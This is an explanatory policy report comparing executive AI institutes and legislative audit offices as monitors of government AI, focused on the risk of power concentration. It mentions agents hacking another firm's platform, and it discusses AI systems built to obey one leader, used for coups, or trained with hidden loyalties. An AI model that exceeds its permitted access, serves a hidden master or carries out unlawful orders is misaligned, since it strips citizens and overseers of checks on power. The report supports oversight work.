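# Legislative bodies or executive AI institutes as monitors of government AI

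## What monitoring government AI means, and who could do it

Government AI means the AI systems that public bodies use in their own work. Tax offices, benefit agencies, police forces, intelligence services and armies all use it. Much of this use raises ordinary questions about cost, accuracy and fairness. A narrower worry is power concentration, a lasting shift of control over the state to a few people, with fewer others able to check or refuse them. A monitor here means a body that regularly gathers evidence on government AI and reports when that AI threatens checks on power. The United States and the United Kingdom each have several public bodies that might do this, some inside the executive (the part of the state that a president or prime minister runs) and some attached to the legislature.

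### How government AI could concentrate power

Even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a leader would no longer need this cooperation if AI systems could do the same work and were set to obey one person or a small group. The report also warns about the heads of AI companies, but a monitor of government AI would mainly watch presidents, ministers and generals.

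People sometimes refuse orders, as several South Korean military commanders did when the president declared martial law in 2024. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites this case and says the refusals probably averted something worse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why American officials resist. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge those who obeyed, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. None of these pressures acts on an AI system, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect agencies to optimise their systems for obedience unless the law requires something else.

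Replacing officials with AI could also reduce leaks. Americans learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders disclosed them. An agency will build its AI systems to keep secrets, so an official with something to hide has a reason to use AI instead of people.

Staff shortages have limited how governments use the powers they already hold. A state may have the legal authority to investigate far more people than its employees can handle. Cheap AI labour removes that limit, and Forethought's concern is that a leader could then enforce the law in full against opponents and leave everyone else alone. AI could expand surveillance in a similar way, since most of the expense has been paying people to read and listen. A leader could do much of this under existing law, without a legislature's approval.

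Courts can halt an unlawful policy by injunction, but only if a case reaches them before the policy has been carried out. AI systems acting across a whole agency at once may finish carrying it out before then. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that injured citizens would have to seek a remedy after the fact, which is harder to win, especially against the federal government. It may also be hard to prove which agency, if any, sent an AI agent that caused damage online.

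O'Keefe and colleagues treat obedience as the default for government AI systems. Forethought instead expects real pressure for these systems to follow the law, and sees the danger in leaders who resist that pressure, crises that cut scrutiny short, and orders whose legality is unclear. On either view, a monitor has to find out what a system is instructed to do when its chief's orders conflict with the law, and who wrote those instructions.

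Most of this is still a forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the best AI systems had not yet transformed how the executive branch works, although they think officials could make many of these changes with existing technology. Forethought's coup scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, which was far beyond anything available in April 2025. Some of that gap has since closed. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told the House of Commons (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026) that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. This measures one skill under test conditions, not how many people with the power to refuse an order have been replaced by software.

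The evidence so far shows only that human refusals and leaks have checked governments in the past, and that armed forces have begun to use the most advanced models. Forethought cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro and for targeting in the conflict with Iran. These cases show AI being used where outsiders see little, but they don't show power shifting within the American state.

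There is also a reasonable case for welcoming the change. Voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and officials who delay can obstruct a lawful policy as easily as an unlawful one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and some of them want AI to have a large role in public administration. So a monitor could not assume that removing such delays is always harmful.

### What a monitor would track

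Forethought lists working out what to monitor among the jobs that still need doing. Its proposals, taken with the arguments above, suggest five things.

- Which coercive functions use AI. Forethought names the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement, where governments hold powers that nobody else has. A chatbot for parking permits can stay off the list. US federal agencies already compile an AI use case inventory, a list of their AI uses that they must publish with some exceptions, but the exceptions take in much military and intelligence work.
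- Who controls the systems. A monitor would ask who may give a system orders, who can rewrite its instructions, how many people must approve a grave action and how many companies supply the technology. Forethought wants no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and wants armed forces to buy from several providers.
- What logs exist. Government contracts often forbid the AI company to retain any data. If the agency keeps no log either, nobody can later reconstruct what officials asked a system to do. Forethought proposes that the US require comprehensive logs and treat them as federal records.
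- Which human checks have gone. This needs a baseline from before automation: which posts and sign-offs existed, which of their holders could say no, and what stands in their place now.
- Who outside the executive can see any of it, whether judges, legislators or auditors, and how much secrecy rules keep from them.

These are mostly facts about organisations, which testing a model in a laboratory cannot reveal. If an agency replaces two hundred analysts with an AI system, for example, its accounts will show the money saved but not the loss of two hundred people who might have objected to something. Secret loyalties are the exception. Forethought warns that a developer could train a system to serve a hidden master while appearing to serve the institution, and an auditor looking for that might need access to the model's internal workings and training data.

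AI may make part of the monitoring easier, because many AI systems record their reasoning as they work, which officials rarely do. Forethought considers AI systems in principle much more auditable than people. Other AI systems could search these records and flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Outside monitors lose this advantage if the agency deletes the records or withholds them.

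### Three kinds of host

An executive AI institute is a government body, under a minister or department, that tests advanced AI models. An audit office examines public spending and programmes for the legislature. A legislative technology office advises a legislature on the effects of new technology. Audit and technology offices are legislative support agencies, which are permanent, nonpartisan bodies that work for a legislature rather than the government of the day.

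| Body | Answers to | Who appoints and removes its head | Who funds it | What it now does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Commerce Department | The administration, without a Senate vote | Congress, through the department's budget | Tests commercial AI for security risks |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Ministers | Ministers and their officials | Parliament, through a departmental budget | Tests advanced models and researches safeguards |
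| Government Accountability Office (GAO), US | Congress | President nominates and Senate confirms, for 15 years; removal takes impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress for cause | Congress, directly | Audits federal programmes and spending |
| National Audit Office (NAO), UK | Parliament | Monarch appoints after a Commons vote, for 10 years; removal takes a vote of both Houses | Parliament, on the advice of a commission of MPs | Audits central government's accounts and the value it gets for money |
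| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), US | Congress, through a board split evenly between the parties | The board chose a director for six years and could dismiss him | Congress, until 1995 | Nothing; it closed in 1995 |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), UK | Both Houses, through a board of members and outside experts | Parliament's own administration | Both Houses | Briefs members on research |

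CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. *What AI's rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, so CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign systems. Its listed tasks do not include monitoring how American agencies use AI on Americans.

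CAISI's chain of command has also been changing. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, an Associated Press investigation, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) and by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, that the centre had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. The last finding needs qualifying, because NIST has a draft CAISI guide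 on evaluation practices out for public comment until February 2027.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023 and describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though the AI minister now sits in both the Cabinet Office and a merged business and science department. The Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Whichever department holds it, the institute works for ministers. It has tested models before release and found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it relies on the companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share anything, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

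The two audit offices have more protection, at least on paper. The GAO's head, the Comptroller General, serves a single long term so that no one president can easily replace him. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, but the president makes the nomination. *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process* (Heckman, 2026) reported that in November 2026 President Trump chose Eric Ueland, a deputy at the White House budget office, to lead the GAO, which had challenged the administration's spending and staffing decisions. The Senate had not confirmed him by 24 November, when *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) described the obstacles. In Britain the prime minister proposes the head of the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General, but needs the agreement of the MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee,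 by custom a member of the opposition.

The technology offices have less to do with monitoring. Congress set up OTA in 1972 to advise it on technology, and POST does a smaller version of that job for Parliament, but neither had the task of inspecting agencies. Forethought still wants Congress to revive OTA, as one way to give legislators enough understanding of AI to oversee it.

### Congress and Parliament

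Working for the legislature means something different in the United States than in the United Kingdom. Americans elect Congress and the president separately, and rival parties often control them, as they will from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress under a Republican president. Forethought expects divided control to give legislators more reason to investigate the executive. They have less reason when one party controls both, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe Congress as driven more by partisanship than by a wish to defend its own powers.

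A British prime minister needs the confidence of the House of Commons, where the governing party normally has a majority. The MPs who would have to act on a monitor's warning are therefore mostly those who keep the government in power. Scrutiny relies more on cross-party committees, the House of Lords and officers with protected terms, such as the Comptroller and Auditor General. However, ministers sit in Parliament and must answer to it in person, unlike American cabinet secretaries. Party loyalty also does not always stop a committee from challenging a minister. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, pressed Narayan, a Labour minister, on whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after several OpenAI agents had hacked another firm's platform. Three days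 later, Narayan made a statement to the House that gave MPs the minister's own account of test results AISI had published in May.

### Four tests for a monitor

A monitor first needs access to records. This depends on whether it has an access power, meaning an enforceable legal right to obtain records from a public body, and whether that right covers secret systems. It also needs the skill to understand the records, which for AI may mean reading millions of log entries or examining a model directly. Finally, it needs freedom from party control, which depends on who can appoint or dismiss its head or cut its budget. A hostile congressional majority can do as much harm here as a hostile president.

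The last test is whether a monitor's warnings change what agencies do. None of these bodies can order an agency to switch off a system, so a warning works only if someone with the power to withhold money, change the law or go to court acts on it.

A body that is well placed to monitor government AI in one respect may be poorly placed in another. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an oversight body can have enough insight into the executive branch while keeping enough independence from the president. An institute inside the executive branch may hear of a new system early, but the superiors of the officials it monitors may also decide whether its director keeps the job. An audit office whose head cannot be dismissed by ministers has more independence, but it may never learn that the system exists.

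## The case for leaving the work with an executive AI institute

CAISI and AISI already do some of the work that monitoring government AI would require. Their engineers examine advanced models with the cooperation of the companies that build them, and both institutes sit inside governments, so they can approach other departments as colleagues. A new monitor might need years to develop the same expertise and relationships, and agencies would go on installing AI in the meantime.

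### What an institute can do from inside

Companies already voluntarily give executive AI institutes access to their models, and some questions about government AI require that access. For example, an auditor reading an agency's contracts would not discover a secret loyalty that a developer had trained into a model.

An official who hands records to an auditor has to expect a critical report and perhaps a hearing. The same official might share them more readily with a technical institute, hoping for advice on how to repair the system. Institute staff with security clearances could also examine systems that officials would not describe to an outsider. Forethought supports part of this argument when it warns that legislatures often lack both access and capacity where governments use AI in secret. The rest is plausible but unproven. Officials hide problems from colleagues too, and AI companies'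 willingness to share their models is poor evidence of what an army or a police force would do.

The best argument for the institute is probably that it can test an AI system before launch. Suppose a tax agency plans to let a system choose whom to investigate. The institute's engineers could give it records of invented taxpayers who differ only in their political donations, then tell it, in the name of a senior official, to pick out political opponents. If it obeyed, the agency could have the developer change it before anyone was investigated. An auditor who arrived a year later would find the problem only after people had been investigated. Correcting the system privately also spares officials embarrassment, which gives them less reason to resist the test.

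Another argument is constitutional. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court decision on the president's power to dismiss officials, Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". On this reasoning, a president who controls the monitor cannot blame an independent office for missing an abuse. Roberts added that agencies shielded from the president often end up more dependent on Congress, so they are independent of only one set of politicians. Supporters of a legislative monitor need to answer that point. But Hamilton's argument relies on voters finding out about the fault, and an institute that has faults fixed quietly prevents that.

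### The early-access order

In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a way for parts of the executive to see new models before almost anyone else. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop two things, in consultation with other officials.

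One is a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the military, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework for developers, who can ask whether a model still under development qualifies and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and the government can also choose those partners together. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Under the order, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

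The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A monitor attached to a legislature would therefore start behind the executive unless it was a trusted partner itself. This supports putting the monitor inside the executive, but it is weaker support for choosing CAISI, because the order does not name CAISI and gives its parent body, NIST, only a consulting role. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the assessments may build on evaluations CAISI has already done. But the NSA makes the main decisions, and its own use of AI is among the things a monitor would most want to examine.

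The order covers use as well as inspection, and directs officials to help agencies obtain cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. Those agencies may have good reasons to want them, since the order is mostly about protecting government networks and infrastructure from attack. But it sets no rules for how agencies may use AI on the population, and requires no report to Congress on what they do with their early access.

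### Neither institute has this job now

CAISI's listed tasks do not include monitoring American agencies, and AISI's published work gives it no role in checking how British departments use the models they buy.

So leaving the work with an institute means giving it a new task. A British minister could quickly assign that task to AISI, and the commerce secretary could probably do the same for CAISI, at least where other agencies agreed to take part. Neither would have to wait for legislation. But their successors could cancel the assignment just as quickly, and without a law the institute would have no right to demand access to anything.

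### Reporting on one's own superiors

The main objection is that the institute would have to report on the people who control it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk unofficially led in 2025, is an example. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes DOGE's plan to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The essay adds that for months it was unclear who was in charge of DOGE. An institute with a monitoring role would have had to ask who controlled the tool and who had checked its choices. Its director would have been questioning a project the president supported while working for a commerce secretary the president could dismiss.

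Inspectors general have long held a similar position in American government, working inside federal departments and agencies to find waste, fraud and other misconduct. Judge Ana Reyes, who heard the case described below, traced the idea to Congress's desire for independent auditors within the departments after Watergate, according to The Washington Times (2025). President Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, saying he had lost confidence in them, and refused Congress's request for fuller reasons. In 2022 Congress tightened the law to require a president to give it 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, with reasons specific to that person.

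On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving the notice and reasons that the law required. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* gives the number, and AccessWDUN (2025), a local news site, reported that all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general were among them. Each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and the agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking for the notice and reasons, but had received no response by September, CBS News reported.

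Eight of the inspectors general sued, including those for defence, health and veterans' affairs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that Reyes thought Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law. But in September 2025 she refused to reinstate them, because the president could then send Congress the missing notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later. She did not accept that losing those 30 days was irreparable harm of the kind that justifies an injunction. Government Executive (2025) quotes her calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". She put off a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial.

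The White House called the dismissed inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", but the emails gave no particular reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any report or investigation led to a dismissal. The offices survived, and by September 2025 Trump had nominated new inspectors general for five agencies and the Senate had confirmed one. A department can therefore still have an inspector general, but that person owes the job to the president whose administration the office examines, and knows that the previous one was dismissed.

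CAISI would start from a weaker position than the inspectors general. A statute restricted their removal, and the senior Judiciary Committee senators from both parties asked the president to obey it. CAISI's director has no comparable protection, and the centre has recently had trouble with the White House and its own leadership, even before anyone asked it to investigate the government. An institute that only tested models for technical faults might provoke less hostility than an inspector general looking for fraud, but it would not be monitoring power concentration.

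### How much a statute could protect

Defenders of the institute can reply that its weakness comes from how the government set it up, and that Congress could fix this. A statute could give the director a fixed term, allow dismissal only for serious failings and require the institute to publish its findings. Until recently, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was a well-known American model. Its members serve seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

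The Supreme Court ended that protection on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, had sued for reinstatement. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC's members clearly exercise this power, since the agency makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court. The decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect them. It probably surprised few lawyers, because the Court had already used emergency rulings to let Trump remove members of several other bodies, including the board that hears federal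 employees' appeals against dismissal (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

CAISI tests, measures and advises, and does none of the things that made the FTC an easy case. The Supreme Court accepted that some offices have no executive power, and it mentioned an earlier case that contrasted law enforcement with "investigative and informative" work done to help Congress legislate. A monitor that only gathers and publishes facts arguably has no executive power either. But the majority wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". CAISI assists the administration, makes agreements with companies on its behalf and belongs to the Commerce Department, which the opinion names among the departments that Congress could take over if Slaughter's argument were right. The surest way to protect the institute's director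 would be to have the institute work for Congress, but it would then no longer be an executive institute.

More narrowly, Congress might be able to let the commerce secretary dismiss CAISI's director only for cause. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court upheld limits on the removal of an independent prosecutor, whom it treated as an "inferior officer", roughly one who works under a more senior official. CAISI's director might well count as one too, and the *Slaughter* majority discussed *Morrison* without overruling it. The secretary would still decide whether cause existed, at least until a court disagreed, and the president could dismiss a secretary who refused to dismiss the director.

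Lower courts are now deciding how far the president's power extends. In June, Wagner (2026) reported in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* that a full appeals court had agreed to hear a challenge to dismissals that the administration bases directly on the Constitution. An appeal over two immigration judges, due in the autumn, could have significant implications for federal workers, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. In November another appeals court was considering the removal of members of two obscure government boards, according to Birle (2026) in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. If these courts side with the president, job protection for an official like CAISI's director will be harder to defend.

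The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may remain an exception. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let one of the Fed's governors argue her case before dismissing her. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that decision narrow. An AI institute could hardly claim the same exception, because the Court connects the Fed's possible special status with the first national banks of the early republic, and AI testing has no comparable history.

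A fixed term would not help much by itself. The majority treated James Madison's 1789 proposal that the comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President" as consistent with presidential control. Congress can therefore set the length of a director's term, but a president could still end it early. A rule requiring notice and reasons might warn Congress and delay a dismissal by a month. *Slaughter* did not decide whether such rules are valid, and the inspectors general's case may now test theirs. Even a valid rule may not protect a director, since Trump ignored the inspectors general's rule in 2025 and they stayed dismissed.

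Publication duties have the best chance of surviving, because *Slaughter* is about who may dismiss officials, and the Court has usually left the rest of a statute in force when it strikes down a limit on removal. Congress could probably still require an institute to publish its test methods, list the government systems it has examined and send its findings to named committees by a fixed date. That would make it easier to notice if the institute stopped reporting, which matters because CAISI recently stopped publishing its research without, as far as is known, breaking any rule. But a duty to report can be ignored, as happened with the 2022 law requiring notice to Congress before an inspector general is removed. A director who can be dismissed at any time may also meet every deadline but leave out the worst findings.

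Spreading the duty beyond one director would help. Schneier and Sanders point to Canada and suggest that each agency be required to publish a detailed account of how every AI use follows a common set of principles. They also want independent inspectors, backed by law, to enforce those principles. An institute could check the agencies' accounts against its own tests, and outsiders could still read the accounts if the institute stopped publishing.

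None of these American rulings limits Parliament. It could pass a law allowing only a vote of both Houses to remove the head of AISI, as is already true of the head of the NAO, and requiring AISI to report directly to MPs. The difficulty is political, because a government with a Commons majority would have to support a bill that reduced its own ministers' control. An AISI with those protections would be close to an audit office with its own laboratory. Parliament might find it simpler to leave AISI under ministers and give the NAO a right to use its laboratory.

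## The case for giving the work to the audit offices

The GAO and the NAO already have much of what an executive institute could get only from a new law. They have a legal right to government records and routinely publish their findings, and ministers cannot dismiss their heads. They are also large. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* reports a workforce of about 3,550 and a net cost of about $940 million. The NAO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports around 1,100 staff and a net cost of £110 million.

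Under this option, Congress and Parliament would ask their existing audit offices to examine government AI regularly, with power concentration as one of the subjects. Both offices already have experience auditing government AI. The GAO, for example, has published reviews of facial recognition in federal law enforcement since 2021.

### From a senator's request to a published audit

A performance audit examines whether a public programme works and follows the rules, not just whether its accounts are correct. Congress initiates most of the GAO's audits, either by requiring them in law or through committee requests. In fiscal 2025 the GAO received 538 requests, issued 671 reports and other products, and made 1,833 recommendations.

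GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is a typical example. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, asked the office to review how the government buys AI. The auditors turned this request into three questions: how agencies buy AI, what difficulties they face, and whether they are ready to share what they learn.

The auditors next picked 13 AI purchases to examine at four agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security (DHS) and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. For the civilian agencies, they searched the public AI use case inventories and news reports, and in one case officials pointed them to a recent system missing from the inventory. The Defense Department publishes no such inventory, so the auditors reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities with department officials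 and chose four. They did not claim that the 13 purchases were representative of the rest.

An audit also needs criteria, the standards auditors use to assess what an agency does. These can come from a statute, an agency's own policy or accepted good practice. In this audit, they came from an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI responsibly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials who ran the systems. Federal auditing standards required them to gather enough evidence to support each conclusion.

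In an audit published on 13 April 2026, the GAO found that none of the four agencies it examined systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. It recommended that each agency change its policy to require this. The GAO gives agencies a draft and reports their response, and in this case all four agreed. After publication, it tracks whether agencies carry out its recommendations.

The whole process took 18 months. The audit continued after control of the Senate passed from Democrats to Republicans, which suggests the GAO can be a steady monitor. But the newest contract in the sample dated from February 2025, 14 months before publication, and an AI system could go from purchase to wide use in less time. The GAO can publish sooner when it has to. In 2026 it released early observations on immigration detention before finishing its review.

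### What auditors ask about an AI system

The GAO has a standard set of questions for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), usually called the AI accountability framework, lists 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions for the agency and procedures for the auditor. The GAO based the framework on interviews, a literature review and a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofit groups.

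Several of the procedures would suit a monitor of power:

- On roles and responsibilities, auditors collect organisation charts and delegations of authority, then interview managers to find out whether people know who is in charge of what.
- On performance, they collect the models, the software code and the operating settings, and run test cases through the models to see whether the agency's results hold up.
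- On human supervision, they collect procedures and assessments of how the work divides between people and the system, and ask the staff involved whether the people have enough part in it.
- On expansion, they look for the conditions under which the agency may use a system more widely or for something new.

GAO also advises agencies to write access to data, models and parameters into their contracts, because a vendor may otherwise refuse to reveal how its product works. The 2026 purchasing audit suggests that agencies have trouble getting these terms. Officials at all five agencies interviewed, including the Commerce Department, said data ownership and intellectual property rights were a problem. The federal disaster agency could not share one system's results with state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract.

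The GAO has not retired the framework. The agency has recommended it to Veterans Affairs in testimony, and its AI topic page still sets out the same four principles. But the framework dates from June 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, and its test procedures suit predictive models better than AI agents that carry out instructions. None of the 31 practices covers whether a system should refuse an unlawful order. An auditor could still raise this under the practice on legal compliance, and could use the one on delegated authority to ask who may rewrite a system's instructions. Auditing these questions well would take skills that the GAO is still building. In August, GAO (2026) rated its own AI work as "foundational or developing".

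### A British examination and its hearing

The NAO's equivalent of a performance audit is a value-for-money examination. The Comptroller and Auditor General decides what to examine, so the work does not need a request from MPs. A team gathers documents, interviews officials and often runs a survey, then checks the facts with the department before publication.

British and American practice differ most in what happens after an audit report is published. The Public Accounts Committee uses National Audit Office (NAO) reports for most of its inquiries, and calls the senior officials responsible for the spending to answer questions in public. The committee then publishes its own report, and the government replies. In 2025-26 the NAO published 61 value-for-money reports and supported 57 of the committee's sessions, usually two a week while Parliament was sitting. GAO reports have no such regular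 hearing. The GAO testified to Congress 46 times in fiscal 2025, though it issued far more reports.

The National Audit Office's main work on AI so far is *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which examined how well the government had prepared to use AI in public services. For the report, the office surveyed departments and other public bodies in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that replied, 37% had put AI into use, typically for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning it. Only 30% had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI.

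Only 15 of the 32 bodies that already used AI said they always or usually identified uses at the level of the whole organisation before putting them into service. In the rest, a team might start using a system before anyone at the centre had listed it. Ministers and Parliament therefore could not have relied on departments to tell them where AI was in use.

The National Audit Office (NAO) survey is now out of date, and repeating it in the same form would miss a lot of AI use. The NAO left out AI that comes built into other software by default and staff's own use of public chatbots. The NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) notes that by May 2026 Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software, had become the main approved AI tool in central government.

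The Public Accounts Committee published its own report on AI in government in March 2025, a year after the NAO's and after a general election. It complained of old computer systems, poor data and slow progress on transparency, and noted that by January 2025 public bodies had published only 33 records under the government's standard for disclosing algorithmic tools. The NAO's 2026 guide covers similar matters, suggesting questions that audit committees inside public bodies might ask about strategy, skills, data, security and pilots. Most of the questions are about whether a project will deliver what it promises, but one is whether anyone is clearly accountable for the safe and ethical use of AI, which comes close to asking who controls it.

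### How much AI the American audits have found

The most useful US figures come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an audit of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The auditors compared the AI use case inventories of 11 agencies and found that total uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. About 61% of the generative uses supported internal work such as drafting and searching for information, and more than half were still being planned, bought or developed.

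The agencies supplied these numbers themselves. The GAO checked for duplicate and missing entries, among other checks, and judged the data reliable enough for a general overview. That standard is reasonable for measuring growth but weak for finding a system that an agency would prefer not to list. An earlier GAO review of 23 civilian agencies, published in December 2023, recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete their inventories.

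The figures also leave out much of the state's coercive power. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory requirement, so the GAO could not include it in the count, though it did ask the department about its difficulties with generative AI. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, was not among the agencies the GAO selected.

The 2026 purchasing audit included the military, and it shows that an auditor can examine a powerful system without examining who controls it. One of its cases was Maven, a programme that uses AI to pick out objects in military imagery. The auditors reported that officials had been unsure which intellectual property and data rights to obtain, and still wanted more training after a two-day meeting on the subject. This finding may help the people who buy Maven, but Congress cannot learn from it who can direct the system or how many people must approve its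 uses.

Some of the purchasing findings matter for power, though nobody presented them that way. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and it came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. AI could enter a police database the same way, without anyone deciding that it should. The Defense Department also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies under a procedure that avoids the normal purchasing rules. GAO had earlier warned that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

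### Facial recognition and immigration enforcement

The closest precedent for monitoring coercive AI is the GAO's work on facial recognition. In 2021 the GAO reviewed federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen of them used the technology in criminal investigations, and all 14 also used systems owned by outside entities, such as states or companies. Only one knew which outside systems its employees were using. When asked about protests, six agencies said they had run searches on images from the unrest of summer 2020, and that the images showed suspected crimes.

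A power monitor should produce findings like this one. The GAO told Congress that 13 agencies could not say which outside systems their officers used to identify people, and it recommended that the agencies start tracking those systems. A second GAO review in 2023 looked at commercial and nonprofit face-search services used by agencies in DHS and the Justice Department. DHS planned to finish a department-wide policy by the end of that year, but the Justice Department had fallen behind on its own policy. The GAO asked the Justice Department for a plan with dates for finishing the policy, so that staff would have rules for protecting civil rights.

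Much more of this technology is now in use. DHS's 2025 inventory listed 238 AI uses, 86 of them for law enforcement (Nextgov, *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*, 2026). The department's Mobile Fortify app lets agents identify people from their faces and fingerprints. It draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants (Bloomberg News, *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database*, 2026).

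The GAO checked that inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That check did not cover whether the systems worked or how they affected people. The entry for Mobile Fortify, for example, is complete but reveals little. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that uses the app, states that it does not own, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to another part of the department. Asked about monitoring for harm to civil liberties, DHS answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal standards.

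DHS's inspector general found a more serious problem. According to EconoTimes, an earlier audit by that office identified 66 AI uses on the department's internal list that it had kept off the public one without a formal justification. An auditor inside the executive therefore caught an omission that checking the public entries could not have revealed. The GAO could also compare the two lists, because its right to records includes those that agencies don't publish.

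Another ICE tool, ELITE, would be a good test of what an audit office can add. It extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers then decide whom to pursue. DHS decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label that requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight, and stresses in its entry for the tool that officers review and validate the leads. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the department for relying on human review, because what the AI shows people influences their decisions. The GAO could examine this for ELITE without settling the general argument. Using the framework's procedure on human supervision, it could find out how many leads an officer reviews in a day, how long each one takes and how often the officer rejects it. If officers accept nearly everything within seconds, their review is a weak check.

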